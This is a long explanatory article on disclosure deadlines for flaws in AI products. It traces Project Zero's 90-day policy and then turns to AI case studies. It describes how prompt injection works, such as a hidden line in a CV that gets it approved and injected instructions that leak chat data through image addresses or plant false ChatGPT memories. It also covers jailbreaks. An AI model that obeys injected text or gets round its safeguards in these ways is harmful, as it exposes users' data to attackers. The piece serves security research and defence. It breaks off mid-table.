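# Disclosure deadlines and publication timing for flaws in AI products

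## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what makes AI flaws different

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting security flaws in software to the people who can fix them and telling the people who depend on the software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm, such as by reading private data or taking over a machine. The vendor, the company that makes the product, usually wants time to fix a vulnerability before outsiders hear of it. The researcher who found it usually wants to publish, because attackers may already know of the flaw and users can't protect themselves until they know too. Most disclosure rules govern when the researcher may publish.

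Researchers now apply the same rules to AI products, such as chatbots, assistants that read a user's e-mail, and the platforms on which companies run models. Some of the flaws they find are ordinary bugs. Others have no known complete repair, so it is less clear how a repair deadline should apply to them.

### From private report to publication

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it later, on a date both sides try to agree on. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, reserves the term "coordinated disclosure" for an older arrangement in which the vendor always set the date. Project Zero sets a disclosure deadline, a date after which the researcher publishes whether or not a fix exists. Until publication the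 flaw is under embargo, meaning everyone who knows of it agrees to keep it private.

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* lists five roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The finder and reporter are often the same person, the researcher. For AI products, the deployer is an organisation that builds on or runs a vendor's AI for its own users. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between researchers and vendors and helps set dates. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a cloud company that writes software and also runs it for its customers is both vendor and deployer. Most chatbots are likewise hosted services, meaning products that run on the vendor's servers, so only the vendor can change them.

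The process starts with a report to the vendor, ideally at an address kept for such reports. The *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers to organisations without their own process, lists a dedicated e-mail address or web form as its first item. The vendor's staff check that the flaw is real, rank it against other work, then build and test a remedy. The vendor then publishes an advisory, a public notice of the flaw, whom it affected and what to do about it. The advisory often carries a CVE identifier, a public serial number that people use to track one vulnerability across tools and organisations. Finally, deployers install the patch.

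CERT/CC places patch installation after publication because customers must know about a patch before they can apply it. On a hosted service, the vendor can fix the product for everyone at once before publishing anything. It can also do this without telling users there was a flaw, which is called a silent fix.

Many vendors set terms for researchers who report flaws. A bug bounty pays them for reports, and a safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take action against those who follow its rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, about 16% took reports under published rules without paying, and 36% had no public channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. A vendor can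 also respond to a report with a won't-fix ruling, a decision that the behaviour is intended, out of scope or not worth repairing.

### One bug, from day 0 to day 81

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is open-source software that companies install to run AI models at scale. In 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a chain of flaws in it that could let an attacker with no password take control of the server. From there the attacker could steal the models, read the data passing through them or alter their answers. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* gives the dates:

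- Day 0 (15 May 2025): Wiz reports the flaws to NVIDIA in private.
- Day 1 (16 May): NVIDIA acknowledges the report.
- Day 81 (4 August): NVIDIA releases a patched version, a security bulletin and three CVE identifiers. Wiz publishes its own account the same day, but holds back further detail on how an attacker would finish the job.

Wiz mentions no deadline in its account, but NVIDIA patched the Triton flaws on day 81, within the 90-day limit that Google Project Zero has made the best known. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days from notification to make a patch available to users. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. For the Triton flaws, that would have been day 111. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. A vendor that commits to shipping a patch within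 a further 14 days may get an extension, and the details then appear by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90.

Disclosure can take longer when the parties agree on the date. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a later Triton bug that let an attacker take the server out of service. The bug was reported on 19 September 2025, and the joint release came 138 days later, on 4 February 2026.

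### What a deadline takes for granted

A countdown like this makes sense only if four things are true of the flaw. For ordinary software, the evidence that they hold is fairly good, though much of it comes from Project Zero's account of its own policy.

1. **A fix exists.** By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had 2,131 reports on its books with a 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them without a patch and counted the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline. Vendors evidently can repair most such bugs in about three months when they have to.

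2. **One party can ship it.** NVIDIA wrote the Triton patch and released it. Often the chain is longer: a chip maker repairs a driver, and the phone makers who use the chip still have to build that repair into their own updates. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, with no technical detail, so that companies further down the chain know to ask.

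3. **Others can tell when it is done.** A patch has a version number, and the researcher can install it and test it. That is what lets Project Zero keep a public scoreboard. In the edition of 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has Oracle repairing five flaws in its VirtualBox program in 36 days, and six reports past their deadline with no fix. Five of those six concern Google's own Android and Pixel products.

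4. **Publishing afterwards does little harm.** Attackers take patches apart to learn what they repair, so silence after a fix mostly keeps defenders in the dark. Project Zero goes further and argues that even its few disclosures without a patch barely help attackers. A typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. Project Zero rests this on what it has observed, and gives no figures for it.

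### Three kinds of AI flaw

In AI, "flaw" covers more than "vulnerability" does in software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The definition includes Triton's bugs, but also much of what a model does when all the code around it is working correctly.

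AI products need servers, log-ins and databases, which have the same ordinary bugs as in other software. All four assumptions hold for the Triton bug: NVIDIA could correct the code, it could ship the correction itself, anybody could check for the new version number, and publication gave operators a reason to upgrade. Operators who ignored the bulletin stayed exposed, as with any server software, and the 30 days in Project Zero's rule are meant to give people time to update.

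Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a language model to score each CV against the job's requirements. If a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview, the model may do so.

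SQL injection, the older flaw in David C's title, looks much the same. Text that a visitor types into a web page reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine can never run data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training a model to give priority to instructions or by marking which passages are data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this flaw the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises limiting the damage by not giving powerful tools to a model that processes e-mail from strangers.

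The CV example fits the four assumptions poorly. There are mitigations but no complete fix. The work is also split, because the model's vendor can train it to resist the attack, but only the company that built the recruiting program can decide what the model is allowed to do with a CV. Outsiders can't easily tell when either has finished. If the candidate's line stops working after an update, a rewording may still work, and David C points out that there are infinitely many rewordings. Close variants of the attack may therefore still succeed when the flaw is published. A vendor can often close one route to harm, for example by removing the model's power to approve a candidate without a human. It can be reasonable to set a deadline for that kind of repair, even though the model remains as easy to fool as before.

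A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker is the user, and no third party's data need be at risk. For example, a user might ask for help breaking into a computer network and find a wording that gets an answer when the model should decline. The safeguards that can fail this way include training the model to refuse, making it unlearn dangerous knowledge, and separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, according to a passage from British government guidance in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026).

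A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had one that drew forbidden cyber content on every query it tried. In December 2025, AISI had found that safeguards were improving but that it could get past those of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

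A vendor can usually block a particular jailbreak with more training or a better filter, but it cannot block the whole class. If the model is a hosted service, the vendor can also ship that fix alone and in one step, which makes jailbreaks easier to handle than prompt injection. This advantage disappears when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues note that companies do not share such reports with one another by default, so the finder has to notify each of them. Checking a fix is awkward because a model may give different answers to the same input. Meta's bounty rules exclude findings that the company cannot reproduce consistently.

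Jailbreaks differ most from Project Zero's bugs in the harm that publishing them can do. Project Zero concedes that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that take little extra work to use, and a jailbreak that consists of a few paragraphs of text takes almost none. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *Securing AI* that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle, often failed, and were more useful as warnings than as weapons. Its sources run only to 2021, however, and some of the obstacles it describes, such as changes in lighting, apply to cameras and not to chatbots. AISI's result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks are brittle. CSET's other main prediction, that patches for such systems would be partial and costly, has held up.

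Vendors' rules follow these differences closely. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied that took a position on each type of flaw, 29 of 32 accepted reports of ordinary system flaws, 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection and 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks, though these numbers are small. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible". Seven vendors excluded some AI findings as expected behaviour of the model. Some companies handle jailbreaks through separate programmes. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* that the NCSC and AISI have welcomed new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to find jailbreaks.

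### What the parties dispute

Project Zero's 90-day deadline runs from the day it notifies the vendor. That date is clear when there is one vendor with one reporting address. Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. A flaw in several companies' models also needs a report to each company, and the 90 days could run separately for each or start for all of them with the first report. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a reporting website, built by Longpre and colleagues, that can send one report to many recipients. This would at least give them the same start date.

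It is harder to decide when a vendor has met the deadline. Project Zero requires a patch that users can get. If a vendor reduces a prompt injection's success rate from one in two to one in a hundred, it is unclear whether that counts as a fix. If the vendor changes a hosted service without announcing it, the researcher may not know that there is a fix to consider. The 30 days for installing a patch are also unnecessary when every user receives the change at the same moment.

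Under a deadline, the researcher decides when to publish, but a vendor with a bounty can set conditions on publication in its terms. The two conflict when the vendor decides not to fix a flaw. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. By the same logic, a researcher could publish a jailbreak as soon as the vendor ruled the report out of scope, even if the text still worked for anyone who copied it. Vendors and researchers have not settled whether a company can decline to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability and still ask the finder to keep it private.

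## How the 90-day deadline came about, 1988 to 2021

Software companies and researchers argued for decades about when to publish flaws before the question came up for AI products. CERT/CC had coordinated reports since 1988, and several organisations had set deadlines by the time Google started Project Zero in 2014. Google chose 90 days, which fell in the middle of those deadlines, then adjusted the rule as vendors objected.

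### The first written rules, 2000 to 2002

Researchers who did not want to wait for a vendor could post a flaw on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. In one week of June 2000, subscribers posted flaws in Linux, the remote-login program OpenSSH and IBM's WebSphere server. Some posts offered exploits, or ready-made attacks. A researcher using the name rain forest puppy (2000) wrote in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* that vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance, or that an unwritten standard required some days' notice. RFPolicy was an attempt to write that standard down.

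The first version of RFPolicy gave a vendor two days to make contact and then five more before publication. Readers sent in more than 400 suggestions, and that October *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave vendors five working days to respond. After that, a vendor had to send the researcher a status report at least every five working days. The policy set no deadline for the repair. It allowed a cooperative vendor whatever time it needed, "within fair reason", but the researcher could publish if the vendor stopped responding.

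These rules depend on whether the vendor is communicating, which it can do even without a complete fix. In that respect they suit prompt injection better than a repair deadline does. They are weaker when the vendor answers every message but repairs nothing, because the embargo then lasts as long as the researcher is willing to wait.

In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's subscribers that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would still withhold exploit code, according to Government Technology. CERT/CC could publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as active attacks or a flaw whose repair required changing an established standard. Its current policy page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, has the same 45-day rule and exceptions.

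Microsoft objected to how much detail researchers published. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, called publishing step-by-step attack instructions "information anarchy". Five computer worms, among them Code Red and Nimda, had just caused billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that all five used flaws for which someone had published instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. He thought administrators could protect themselves without such detail, just by installing the patch.

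The copied code is good evidence that the worms' writers used published work. But Culp also wrote that vendors had released the patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and that few people had installed them. Waiting longer for vendors to release patches would therefore not have stopped these worms. Withholding the attack code or installing the patches faster might have slowed them. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, took the other side in *Full Disclosure* (2001), accusing Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities.

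The following February, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal tried to formalize good practice by submitting a draft "Responsible Disclosure Process" to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Internet-Draft for "Responsible Disclosure Process" released* (Christey, 2002) described the draft as a first step and stressed that the IETF had made no commitment to it.

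### From 60 days to 90

By 2010 "responsible disclosure" was the usual name for reporting a flaw privately and letting the vendor choose the publication date. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010), members of Google's security team, wrote that more and more vendors were invoking the name to put off repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. They proposed an upper limit of 60 days for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. The limit would depend on the work involved, with more time for an error in a product's design than for a simple memory bug.

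In September Evans and colleagues added that they did not expect vendors to fix every flaw in 60 days. They had asked how long a critical flaw should be kept from users before it was better to tell them, so that users could switch off a service or restrict access to it. That reason for a deadline holds even if no patch ever comes, provided users can switch something off. For instance, a company that runs an AI assistant could stop it from reading outside e-mail.

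Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" in the same month as Google's post. Its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed "coordinated" instead, as a way past an endless debate.

Other organisations were meanwhile shortening their deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), then part of Hewlett-Packard, cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 in March 2014, according to eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions* (2015). ZDI reported an Internet Explorer flaw to Microsoft in November 2013 and published it in May 2014, after 191 days. Microsoft released a patch 20 days later. eWeek suggested that publication might have prompted Microsoft to act, although the patch may have been due then anyway.

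Google announced Project Zero on 15 July 2014. In *Announcing Project Zero*, Evans (2014) promised to work with vendors to get fixes to users "in a reasonable time", without giving a number of days. Ben Hawkes, a member of the team, later wrote that the 90-day deadline had applied since the team formed early that year. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to all its researchers, it cited deadlines of 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI. It called its own "middle-of-the-road" and considered it reasonable for the state of the industry at the time. Google argued that sophisticated attackers often knew of a flaw already, but did not estimate how long a flaw usually stays unknown to them. The 90 days reflect vendors' capacity to fix flaws and the deadlines other organisations already set.

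### The quarrel with Microsoft, January 2015

Project Zero reported two flaws in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft in 2014. Both could give someone who already had access to a computer an administrator's control over it. It reported the first on 30 September and published it at the end of December. It reported the second on 13 October and published it on 11 January 2015, as The Register's *DAMN YOU! Microsoft blasts Google over zero-day blabgasm* (2015) recounts. Microsoft had planned to release a fix in its regular monthly update on 13 January and had asked Google to wait the two days. That update fixed both flaws, according to CIO's *Microsoft patches Windows bugs that got under its skin*.

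Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft, replied in Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015). He wrote that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". His case against fixed deadlines had three main parts:

- **Users can't act on the news.** Most customers rely on the vendor's update and take no steps of their own, so early publication mainly informs attackers.
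- **Attackers rarely get there first.** Betz wrote that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix came out, and that flaws published without a fix had a far worse record.
- **Repairs differ.** Changing an online service is a different job from changing an old platform on which tens of thousands of people have built applications.

Betz gave no figures for the second claim, which is the most important. A company can count only the attacks it detects, so a flaw that a skilled attacker uses quietly may look unexploited. The third claim is harder to dismiss, but if vendors of old platforms deserve more than 90 days, a vendor that can change a hosted service in one step may deserve less.

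Microsoft's own policy also made exceptions, allowing it to publish an advisory about another company's unpatched flaw if that company did not respond, if attackers were using the flaw, or if the details were already public. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) treated Microsoft's complaint as hypocritical. It accused the company of having forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when Microsoft employed much of the security profession directly or through consultancies.

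Google kept the deadline but made it more flexible. From February 2015, a deadline that fell on a weekend or an American public holiday moved to the next working day. Google also introduced the 14-day extension, which it called a grace period. Under these rules, Project Zero would have waited to disclose the second Windows flaw until Microsoft released its fix on 13 January.

Google also published results in support of the policy. Vendors had by then fixed 154 Project Zero bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 fixed bugs that Project Zero had filed since 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days. The 95% figure is weak evidence of improvement because both counts leave out bugs that were still open, and a bug filed after mid-November could not yet have taken more than 90 days to fix.

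### How a deadline changes incentives

The vendor pays for a repair, but its customers suffer most of the harm if the repair comes late. While a flaw stays secret, customers cannot demand a fix or switch products because of it, so the vendor loses little by waiting. Google Project Zero reports such delays. For more than ten years before the deadline, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

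A deadline puts pressure on the vendor to act sooner, because customers will learn of the flaw on a known date and a vendor that isn't ready will have to explain why. But when a vendor misses the date, attackers who had not found the flaw learn of it too. Whether users gain overall depends on how much sooner vendors repair flaws, how often they miss the deadline, and how much more dangerous a flaw becomes once it is public.

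According to Google Project Zero, vendors fixed 1,867 flaws in time and missed the deadline on 60 between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. That is about 31 fixes for every miss.

As a rough calculation, suppose the deadline brings each of the 31 repairs forward by 90 days, and the one missed flaw stays unpatched for 30 days after publication. The earlier repairs spare users 2,790 days of exposure to secret flaws, but the missed flaw is public for 30 days when it would otherwise have been secret. The deadline then harms users overall only if a public, unpatched flaw is more than about 94 times as dangerous per day as a secret one. If the deadline brings each repair forward by only 10 days, the threshold falls to about 11 times.

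Nobody in the 2015 quarrel offered a measurement of that danger. The calculation also depends on the missed flaw being fixed after a month. If a flaw has no complete fix, public exposure continues indefinitely, and the result can favor not publishing unless the news helps users protect themselves.

The evidence on how much sooner vendors repair flaws is more limited. Google Project Zero compared bugs in the same target over seven years and found that one vendor's response had become 40% faster. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero named neither vendor and had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so other changes at those companies may explain part of the gain. Some vendors also prioritized Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline, so flaws found by other researchers may have taken longer to fix. Data on Project Zero's own bugs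 would not show that delay.

The incentive also depends on vendors believing that the deadline will be enforced. A vendor that expects an extension has less reason to hurry, which is a reason to give every flaw the same deadline even when some are harder to repair. Project Zero gave up the sliding scale that Google's team had proposed in 2010, and by July 2025 it had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines.

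### Better patches, and time to install them

By 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports under the deadline, but Willis (2020) wrote that too many of these quick patches blocked the reported attack without fixing its cause, so an attacker could get around them with a small change. Project Zero could also publish as soon as it judged a bug fixed, and some vendors found that judgement unpredictable.

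For 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 even when a patch came out sooner, unless both sides agreed on an earlier date. A vendor that patched on day 20 would give its users 70 days to install the patch before the details came out. If the patch proved incomplete, Project Zero would add the new details to the existing report, which might already be public, and would not give the vendor a new deadline.

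If the 2020 rule were applied to AI flaws, nobody would have to decide whether a defence against prompt injection counts as a fix, because the report would be published on day 90 regardless. But the rule's treatment of incomplete patches would be much harsher. A defence that fails against a reworded attack could count as incomplete, and the rewording that worked could then go straight into a public report.

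The trial did not change vendors' behaviour much. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long they took to develop patches, and vendors still worried that details were appearing before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore moved to its 90+30 rule in 2021, which counts the time for installing a patch separately. The rules produced different publication dates for the same bug:

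| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 100, with a grace period | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Once the researcher judged it fixed | Some time after the patch | After day 90, at the researcher's discretion |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2021 | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

The added 30 days give people time to install patches. The worms of 2001 spread because people had not installed patches that already existed. Willis acknowledged that defenders would wait longer for the details they use to test patches and detect attacks. He meant the 90 days as a starting point that most vendors could meet, and expected Project Zero could probably move to 84 and 28 days in 2022. But he still described 90+30 as the current model in July 2025, when the team began announcing reports early without changing the deadline.

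### Spectre and Meltdown

Google Project Zero's longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors that could let a program read data it had no right to see. Chip makers learned of the flaws in 2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018. Because the flaws were in chips that people already owned, software updates could reduce the danger but not remove it. Project Zero lists the case at 216 days, 126 more than its 90-day rule allowed.

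With the extra time, vendors could have mitigations ready on the day of publication but not a full fix, because no software update could redesign the chips. It is hard to judge whether they needed all 126 days, since Google Project Zero lists the extension without explaining it. Project Zero does warn that when companies share reports under embargo, the risk of leaks rises, patches come out more slowly, and the choice of whom to include becomes inconsistent. It therefore declines by default to pass its reports to third parties.

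Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline for hardware flaws after Spectre and Meltdown rather than write a separate rule, and it discusses the hard cases one by one. It accepts that old designs can make timely repairs extremely difficult, but it believes that chip makers can still produce mitigations in reasonable time and that deadlines have pushed them to invest more in security.

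## The first reports of prompt injection and chatbot data leaks, 2022 to 2024

The first report of prompt injection to a vendor was private. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, a young security company in Pittsburgh, told OpenAI that a user's text could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI then sold to developers for use in their own programs. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt half an hour later, and Preamble sent more examples the next day.

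Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and did not publicize it. Jeremy McHugh, its chief executive, writes in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the attack was so simple and effective that the company chose not to share its method. Preamble also had a commercial interest in the flaw. That same month, it filed a provisional patent on ways to mitigate the attack, and Preamble (2024) announced the grant more than two years later.

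### September 2022

The attack stayed secret for 125 days, until Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) described it in a preprint on 5 September, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. Several of Preamble's staff co-wrote the preprint, which also mentioned the report to OpenAI. Branch and colleagues had tried the attack on GPT-3 and on three older models that anyone could download. It succeeded in 42.5% of trials on one of the older models and 67.5% on the other two. Those models fill in missing words and do not follow instructions, so their weakness may not be quite the same as GPT-3's. If it is the same, they would have remained exposed even if OpenAI had completely fixed GPT-3.

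Few people seem to have noticed the preprint. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Riley Goodside with making the flaw public, though he posted his examples on Twitter six days after the preprint appeared, on 11 September. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, and a line in the passage made it print a phrase he had chosen instead. This still worked when his instructions warned the model that the passage might contain such a trick.

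The next day, software engineer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He compared it to SQL injection and hoped that OpenAI could offer an equivalent of parameterised queries. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took instructions and data separately, and that the attack still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison thought his idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the language models of the time.

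Other defences failed within days. Goodside proposed putting the user's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but another user found a way around it. Others suggested having a second model look for attacks, but someone showed that the same text could fool both models. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

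### What the private months achieved

The embargo did not lead to a repair. Preamble concedes in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) that GPT-3 had no "quick, easy fix" and that the flaw was still there months later. Its published record of the exchange contains no reply from OpenAI after the first acknowledgement.

Keeping a flaw secret can still be worthwhile if it keeps an attack from people who would use it, but in 2022 there was little to protect. As McHugh says, GPT-3 had no memory, no tools and no internet connection, so at worst an attacker could make it write forbidden text or give a false label. At least one outsider also found the flaw within about four months, which fits Google's argument that the person who finds a secret flaw is rarely the only one.

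Preamble used the time to design a defence that marked a developer's words as trusted and a user's as untrusted, then sought a patent on it. Outside the two companies, developers were building on GPT-3 without knowing about the problem, and people who might have tested defences had no reason to start. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports experiments from 2022, calls systematic defences "largely unexplored" at the time. It claims that extra training stopped most of the attacks on GPT-3-based models, which suggests that partial protection was already possible.

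Publication did bring attacks. On 15 September the recruitment company Remoteli.io launched a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that answered posts about remote work. Users soon got it to repeat gibberish and, in one case, to threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records the episode as a hijacking. The company launched the bot four days after Goodside's posts, so it either had not seen the public warning or had not changed its plans in response. The bot held no private data, and the damage was mostly embarrassment.

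Preamble released its original report on 22 September. Jon Cefalu, the researcher who had sent it, explained in a comment on a post by Schneier (2022) that the flaw was now in the news and that people had used the attack in the wild. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would have come out on 1 August, five weeks before the preprint. OpenAI would not have had a complete fix by then either, but developers would have had five more weeks to decide what to let GPT-3 do.

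### Chatbots that leaked data through images

By 2023 chatbots could read web pages and users' files, so an injected instruction could reach private information. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found a way to send that information to an attacker. A chatbot's reply can include an image from an outside server, which the user's browser requests by its web address. An injected instruction could make the chatbot include an image from the attacker's server and put part of the conversation in its address. The server would then receive that text without the user clicking anything.

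Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI in early April 2023, by e-mail because the company had no bug bounty then. He recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that there was "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* said that he had received no response at all, but Rehberger's own account from December 2023, which is better evidence, mentions "lengthy discussions" with OpenAI in April.

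Other vendors repaired the same leak faster:

- **Microsoft** fixed Bing Chat in May 2023 with a browser rule that generally stopped it from loading images.
- **Anthropic** took two weeks. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* dates the report to 12 July 2023, Anthropic's confirmation to 18 July and the closing of the case to 26 July. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, now showed an image only after the user clicked to allow it.
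- **GitHub** stopped its programming assistant, Copilot Chat, from showing images from untrusted sites. Willison described that repair in June 2024 and listed the same leak in products from Google and Amazon.

OpenAI added features without fixing the leak. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger complained that the leak would have been easy to fix in April and was getting harder to fix, because more plug-ins now relied on ChatGPT displaying outside images. In November OpenAI let paying customers build their own versions of ChatGPT. Rehberger made one that asked people for their e-mail address and password and sent the answers to a server he controlled. He reported it on 13 November and published it on 12 December, before OpenAI made any change, according to SecurityWeek.

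OpenAI had released the first mitigation by 21 December without telling Rehberger, who worked out what had changed by examining the app. ChatGPT's web version now checked with an OpenAI server whether an image address was safe before loading it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but thought it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites.

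The check was incomplete. Rehberger made 36 addresses, each representing one letter or digit, and reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that the check allowed 9 of them, so an attacker could still slowly extract a little text. The iPhone app had no check. Each app had to query the server itself, so OpenAI needed to add the check to every app separately. Rehberger warned about this, and in 2024 OpenAI released Mac and Android apps with the same flaw.

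### The ChatGPT memory reports of 2024

In 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT, which stored facts about a user for use in later conversations. Rehberger found that a document or image from a stranger could add false memories or delete all the real ones. He reported this in May, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning that it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability.

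Rehberger objected in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* that the flaw had nothing to do with model safety, since it let an outsider alter data in a user's account and so influence every later conversation. He also noticed that ChatGPT had become harder to trick through web pages, apparently because OpenAI had quietly added defences, though he could still sometimes get past them.

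In June he sent OpenAI a fuller demonstration that combined the memory flaw with the image leak in the Mac app. One visit to a malicious page planted a memory, and for as long as that memory remained, ChatGPT sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer. Schneier (2024), in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, describes the result as a verbatim copy of all input and output. The original report had concerned false information, which a user might spot and delete.

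OpenAI released a repaired Mac app in September, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference in Canada on 20 September. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* states that OpenAI had stopped the theft through images but that a website could still plant memories.

### Closing the exit while the injection remains

To steal data, Rehberger's attacks needed both an injection and a route for sending the data out, such as an image request. Unlike the injection, this route runs through ordinary software, so a programmer can close it with a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the browser refuses to load outside images, no wording of the attack can make it send data through an image request.

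It is hard to block data leaks without disabling something that users want. Microsoft's strict rule removed most images, while OpenAI kept more of them but left gaps. OpenAI strengthened its check around August 2025, when Rehberger was publishing a month-long series on AI flaws. Under the newer rule, ChatGPT may open an address that OpenAI's web crawler has already found or that the user typed, but not one that the model has just invented. An attacker can still extract small amounts of data by having the model choose among existing pages. Spânu and Shadwell, who work at OpenAI, call the measure "one concrete step", and Rehberger adds that it does nothing to stop the injection itself.

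New features also create new ways for data to leak. In December 2024 the security company Tenable began reporting to OpenAI that a web page could plant and extract ChatGPT memories through a second model that ChatGPT used for browsing. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed no solution when it was published. In July 2026 Willison described a leak in Claude's web-reading tool, which Anthropic fixed by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it read.

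A researcher can check whether a vendor has closed a route for leaking data by seeing whether data still reaches a test server, so a disclosure deadline is workable for this kind of repair. But closing every such route would not have protected users from false memories, because that harm occurs inside the product.

### Whether publication caused the repairs

| Flaw | Private report | Vendor's reply | Publication | Change |
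|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3 | 3 May 2022 | Receipt confirmed the same day | 5 September 2022 | No complete fix |
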